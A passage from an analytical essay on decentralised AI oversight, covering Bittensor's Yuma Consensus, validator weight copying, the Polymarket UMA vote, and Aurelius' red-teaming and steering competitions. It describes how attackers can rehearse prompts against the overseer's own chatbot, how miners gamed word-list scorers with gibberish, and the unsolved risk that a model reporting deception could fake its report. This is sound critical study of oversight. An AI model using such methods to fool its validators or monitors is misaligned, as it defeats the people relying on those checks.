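The middle column looks tolerable, and a developer who checked the panel on ordinary letters might not notice a problem. The last column matters more in a contest, because a red-teamer can privately try a thousand versions of the savings letter on the same model and submit one that it approves. Dezfouli and colleagues had to train their adversary on a crude simulation of its human targets, but when an overseer copies from a chatbot, the attacker can practise on the same chatbot.

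curl's maintainers have seen a related effect from the other side. Stenberg noticed that separate people now send in very detailed duplicates of each other's reports, of a kind he thinks people couldn't have produced unaided. Ten reporters who use similar tools may therefore contribute much less than ten independent searches, while somebody still has to read all ten reports.

### How Bittensor turns scores into rewards

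A network that pays people to judge may attract many independent judges. Bittensor is the largest attempt to do this for AI. It is a blockchain with its own token, TAO, and a market value of about $2 billion (Lui and Sun, 2025, *Bittensor Protocol*). It consists of subnets, separate markets for different kinds of AI work, such as translating text or storing data.

In each subnet, participants called miners do the work, and validators score it. New tokens go 41 per cent to miners, 41 per cent to validators and 18 per cent to the subnet's creator. Other token holders can add to a validator's stake by delegating their tokens to it, and they receive a share of its earnings.

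The scores become rewards through a procedure called Yuma Consensus:

1. Each validator gives every miner a score.
2. For each miner, the network finds the stake-weighted median, which is the score with half of the validators' stake on either side.
3. It cuts outlying scores back towards that median.
4. It pays miners in proportion to the stake-weighted total of the trimmed scores.
5. It pays validators more when their scores have stayed close to the median over time.

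Suppose two large validators with a combined 70 per cent of the stake score a miner at 0.1, and three small ones with the other 30 per cent score it at 0.9. The stake-weighted average would be 0.34, but the stake-weighted median is 0.1. The network therefore trims the three high scores to 0.1 and pays the miner as if every validator had given that score. The three small validators also earn less because they disagreed.

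The trimming stops a minority of validators from voting large rewards to a friend. It works as long as validators with more than half of the stake judge honestly and well. If only the three small validators saw what was valuable in the miner's work, they had no effect on the reward and were penalised for trying to raise it.

### Stake, agreement and quality

Lui and Sun analysed daily records from all 64 subnets between March 2023 and February 2025, covering 121,567 wallets. In the median subnet, the richest 1 per cent of wallets held 90 per cent of the stake. In more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1 per cent of wallets held a majority of the stake, which is enough to set every stake-weighted median.

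The 90 per cent figure includes miners, who don't need much stake to do their work. Among validators alone, the top 1 per cent held 66 per cent of the stake in the median subnet, which is still extreme. Counting wallets can understate the concentration of ownership, because one owner may control several wallets. It can also overstate it, because one large validator may vote with tokens that thousands of people have delegated to it.

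Lui and Sun also calculated the correlations between stake, reward and performance. A correlation of 1 means that two quantities rise together along a straight line, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship.

| Correlation between | Validators | Miners |
|---|---|---|
| Stake and reward | 0.80 to 0.95 | 0.50 to 0.80 |
| Stake and performance | 0.45 to 0.65 | About 0 |
| Performance and reward | About 0.50 | 0.10 to 0.30 |

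They conclude that stake drives rewards and that quality has little effect. For validators, the strong link between stake and rewards is partly by design, because the network pays them in proportion to a vote that stake decides. The miners' figures are more worrying, since miners are supposed to earn by doing good work. But the correlation can't show whether stake raises miners' rewards or rewards raise their stake, since miners who have earned a lot and leave their tokens in place will have a large stake.

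The bigger problem is how Lui and Sun measure performance. For validators, they use a score for how closely ratings match the median, and for miners, a trust score that reflects agreement among the validators. Neither score compares the work with an outside standard, so a subnet in which every validator approved the same worthless submissions would score very well. Nobody can tell from these data whether Bittensor pays for quality, only that miners' pay doesn't closely track validators' agreement.

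Both researchers work at FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, so they may have an interest in the result. Their data end the day before Bittensor changed how it values subnets, and the concentration may have changed since. They found that larger and older subnets were less concentrated.

### Validators who copy

A validator who is paid for matching the median can submit the scores that others have published and get full credit for agreement without looking at the work. Participants call this weight copying.

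Copying also concentrates power more than the stakes show. If one validator with 10 per cent of the stake does careful work and others with a combined 45 per cent copy its scores, it decides every median, so a prompt-writer only has to fool that validator to fool the network. If it stops checking too, the network will keep producing scores that agree perfectly but contain no information.

Lui and Sun propose paying validators more for higher consensus scores, and suggest that this would discourage copying. It seems more likely to encourage copying, because a validator who closely copies the median gets a nearly perfect consensus score. Hiding scores until every validator has submitted would stop direct copying within a round, but it helps less when the same miners do similar work every day, since yesterday's scores are a good guess at today's. Control cases with known answers would catch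 a copier only if the other validators had got them wrong.

They also tested capping each wallet's stake at the 88th percentile, and found that this raised the number of wallets needed for a majority. The cap only works if an owner can't divide a large stake among many wallets, which is easy to do on an anonymous network. The influence limits that Resnick and Sami studied depend on the number of false accounts for the same reason.

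### A quarter of the votes

The clearest public dispute about a concentrated stake comes from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. Polymarket sends disputed outcomes to UMA, a system in which token holders vote on the answer. Voters who end up in the minority lose a small part of their stake.

In March 2025, Polymarket ran a market on whether Ukraine would agree to a minerals deal with Donald Trump before April, and users traded about $7 million on it. The two governments hadn't signed a deal, but UMA's token holders voted to settle the market as "yes". Users who examined the votes said that one holder had cast about five million tokens from three accounts, roughly a quarter of the total. Polymarket acknowledged that the result went against its users' expectations and its own clarification of the rules, but it refused refunds because it said the market had not failed.

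A quarter of the votes is not a majority, so other voters must have chosen "yes" too, but someone with a quarter needs only a third of the remaining votes to reach half. Like the lone reviewer of the savings letter, voters who expect a large holder to choose "yes" also have a reason to follow, because they lose stake if they are right but outvoted.

The blockchain shows how many tokens were cast for each side, but not why. The large holder might have bet on "yes" and voted to win the bet, or might have sincerely thought that statements by the two governments amounted to an agreement. It also isn't certain that "no" would have won without those accounts. The case is famous because the outcome looked wrong, so we can't use it to estimate how often such votes go wrong. People who lost money noticed within hours and complained, but if a misleading letter entered alignment data in the same way,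 nobody would have a lost bet to alert them.

### The original design of Aurelius

Aurelius, the project that prompted the 2025 exchange about human blue teams, runs on Bittensor as Subnet 37. Aurelius' *Protocol Architecture* describes three roles in the original design. A miner writes a prompt that makes a language model misbehave, uses automatic tools to score the answer for harmfulness, and submits the prompt, answer and scores. Validators rerun the prompt on the same model and check that they get the same answer and scores and that the failure is meaningful. A governing body called the Tribunate writes the scoring rules, approves the tools, sets the rewards and decides what goes into the dataset.

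Machines can check much of this. Each submission comes with a hash, so validators can tell if anyone has altered it. But if a miner submitted the version of the savings letter with the loss on page three, the hash would match, the answer would be reproducible, and a tool that detects toxic language would not flag it. Validators would have to decide for themselves whether the letter was misleading.

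Aurelius' validators would face the same pressure to agree as other validators on Bittensor. According to Aurelius' *Incentives*, they may lose stake or be suspended for departing from the consensus, failing spot checks or missing clear failures. Penalising departures from the consensus fits badly with the claim in Aurelius' *Introduction* that the system works "through contestation, not consensus", though the spot checks do counteract the pressure to agree.

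Aurelius's design has some sensible protections against fraud. Validators don't know whose submission they are judging, and the Tribunate changes the rules and the conditions of its audits from time to time. Aurelius also looks for collusion between miners and validators by searching for statistical outliers. This would catch one validator who favoured one miner, but it would miss a group large enough to set the average, and it might flag an honest validator who noticed something the others had overlooked.

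The Tribunate, initially run by the core team, is the real overseer here. An attacker who fools validators on a single submission adds one bad record to the data, but a flaw in the Tribunate's scoring rules affects every submission, because validators who follow the rules will reproduce it. Aurelius plans to open the Tribunate to outside contributors over time, which would bring in more points of view but also give attackers a way to join.

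### From human prompts to simulated agents

Aurelius has since moved away from this plan. According to TAO Daily's *Dissecting the Coolest AI Alignment Model Built by Aurelius’ Ecosystem*, McCaffrey told the interviewers Mark Creaser and Siam Kidd that human labelling was slow and expensive, and that a few people at each large company wrote much of the data. He proposed synthetic data instead, which models generate and evaluate, with validators applying written sets of ethical principles. TAO Daily covers Bittensor enthusiastically, so its praise for the project carries little weight, but it also reports that Aurelius still needed a way to prove that a miner had run the model it claimed to have run.

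In a later white paper, Aurelius proposes what it calls Organic-Synthetic data, meaning records of simulated agents that live in a shared world, remember past events and bear the consequences of their actions. Participants compete to improve the simulated worlds. The idea comes from biology, where cooperation evolved because it was advantageous. If the world is built so that concern for others is the best long-term strategy, the agents should arrive at it, and a model trained on their experiences should learn it too. According to the abstract, the method could in principle align models of any capability.

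This partly avoids the objection that stronger red-teamers would break the humans who supply the data, because people would no longer supply it example by example. They would still decide what the simulated world rewards and how to score the results. If competitors adjust their worlds to raise a score, a flawed score will reward flawed worlds, and faults may be harder to spot in a long simulation than in a letter. The claim about unlimited capability also needs an argument that agents far more intelligent than the designers couldn't find a strategy that outperforms concern for others. The abstract asserts that the equilibrium has this property but doesn't argue for it.

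### Scoring without human judges

In 2026, Aurelius and Macrocosmos, which ran Subnet 37 before Aurelius did, set up a smaller joint competition with fully automated scoring. According to Macrocosmos' *Aurelius Steering Competition*, miners submit a direction, a list of 3,840 numbers that the organisers add to a language model's internal state while it writes. A good direction makes the model express a chosen concept, such as birthday cakes or hedging. Fixed word lists and similar detectors check whether each answer expresses the concept.

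Gibberish can easily satisfy detectors like these. A miner who steered the model hard enough could make it repeat words about birthday cakes until the text made no sense, and still score. In response, the organisers lowered scores for stronger steering. They also had the unsteered model judge whether each answer was a coherent reply, and gave no points for those that weren't. This judge wrongly rejects 15 to 20 per cent of the model's ordinary answers, so honest miners lose some points.

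This is a fair example of a defence recovering after a failure. The organisers could repair it because anyone can see that a page of repeated words about cake is a bad answer. They plan to move on to concepts such as deception and sycophancy, according to TAO Daily's *Apex x Aurelius*, but the method has a problem with these. A word list can find "perhaps" in a hedged answer, but the first misleading letter to the teachers contained no suspicious words or false sentences. When someone asked on the livestream announcing the competition whether a model that can report on another model's deception could also fake its report, McCaffrey acknowledged that nobody has solved this.

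### Whether the data works

Aurelius' *Data Access* describes public dashboards, versioned datasets and search tools, mostly as plans. As of October 2026, there appears to be no published independent test of Aurelius' data and no released dataset that outsiders could test. When Aurelius announced the later white paper on LessWrong, it asked readers how to check the data's effectiveness other than by scoring models trained on it.

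In a simple first test, researchers could train one copy of a model on Aurelius' data and another on the same number of examples from ordinary human labelling or a plain synthetic method, then give both to attackers who had no part in producing either set. They could also pay specialists to spend several hours examining each of a few hundred records the validators had approved, without seeing the validators' scores. The share the specialists rejected would be a first estimate of how often the overseers had been wrong, which the network's own measures of agreement can't provide.
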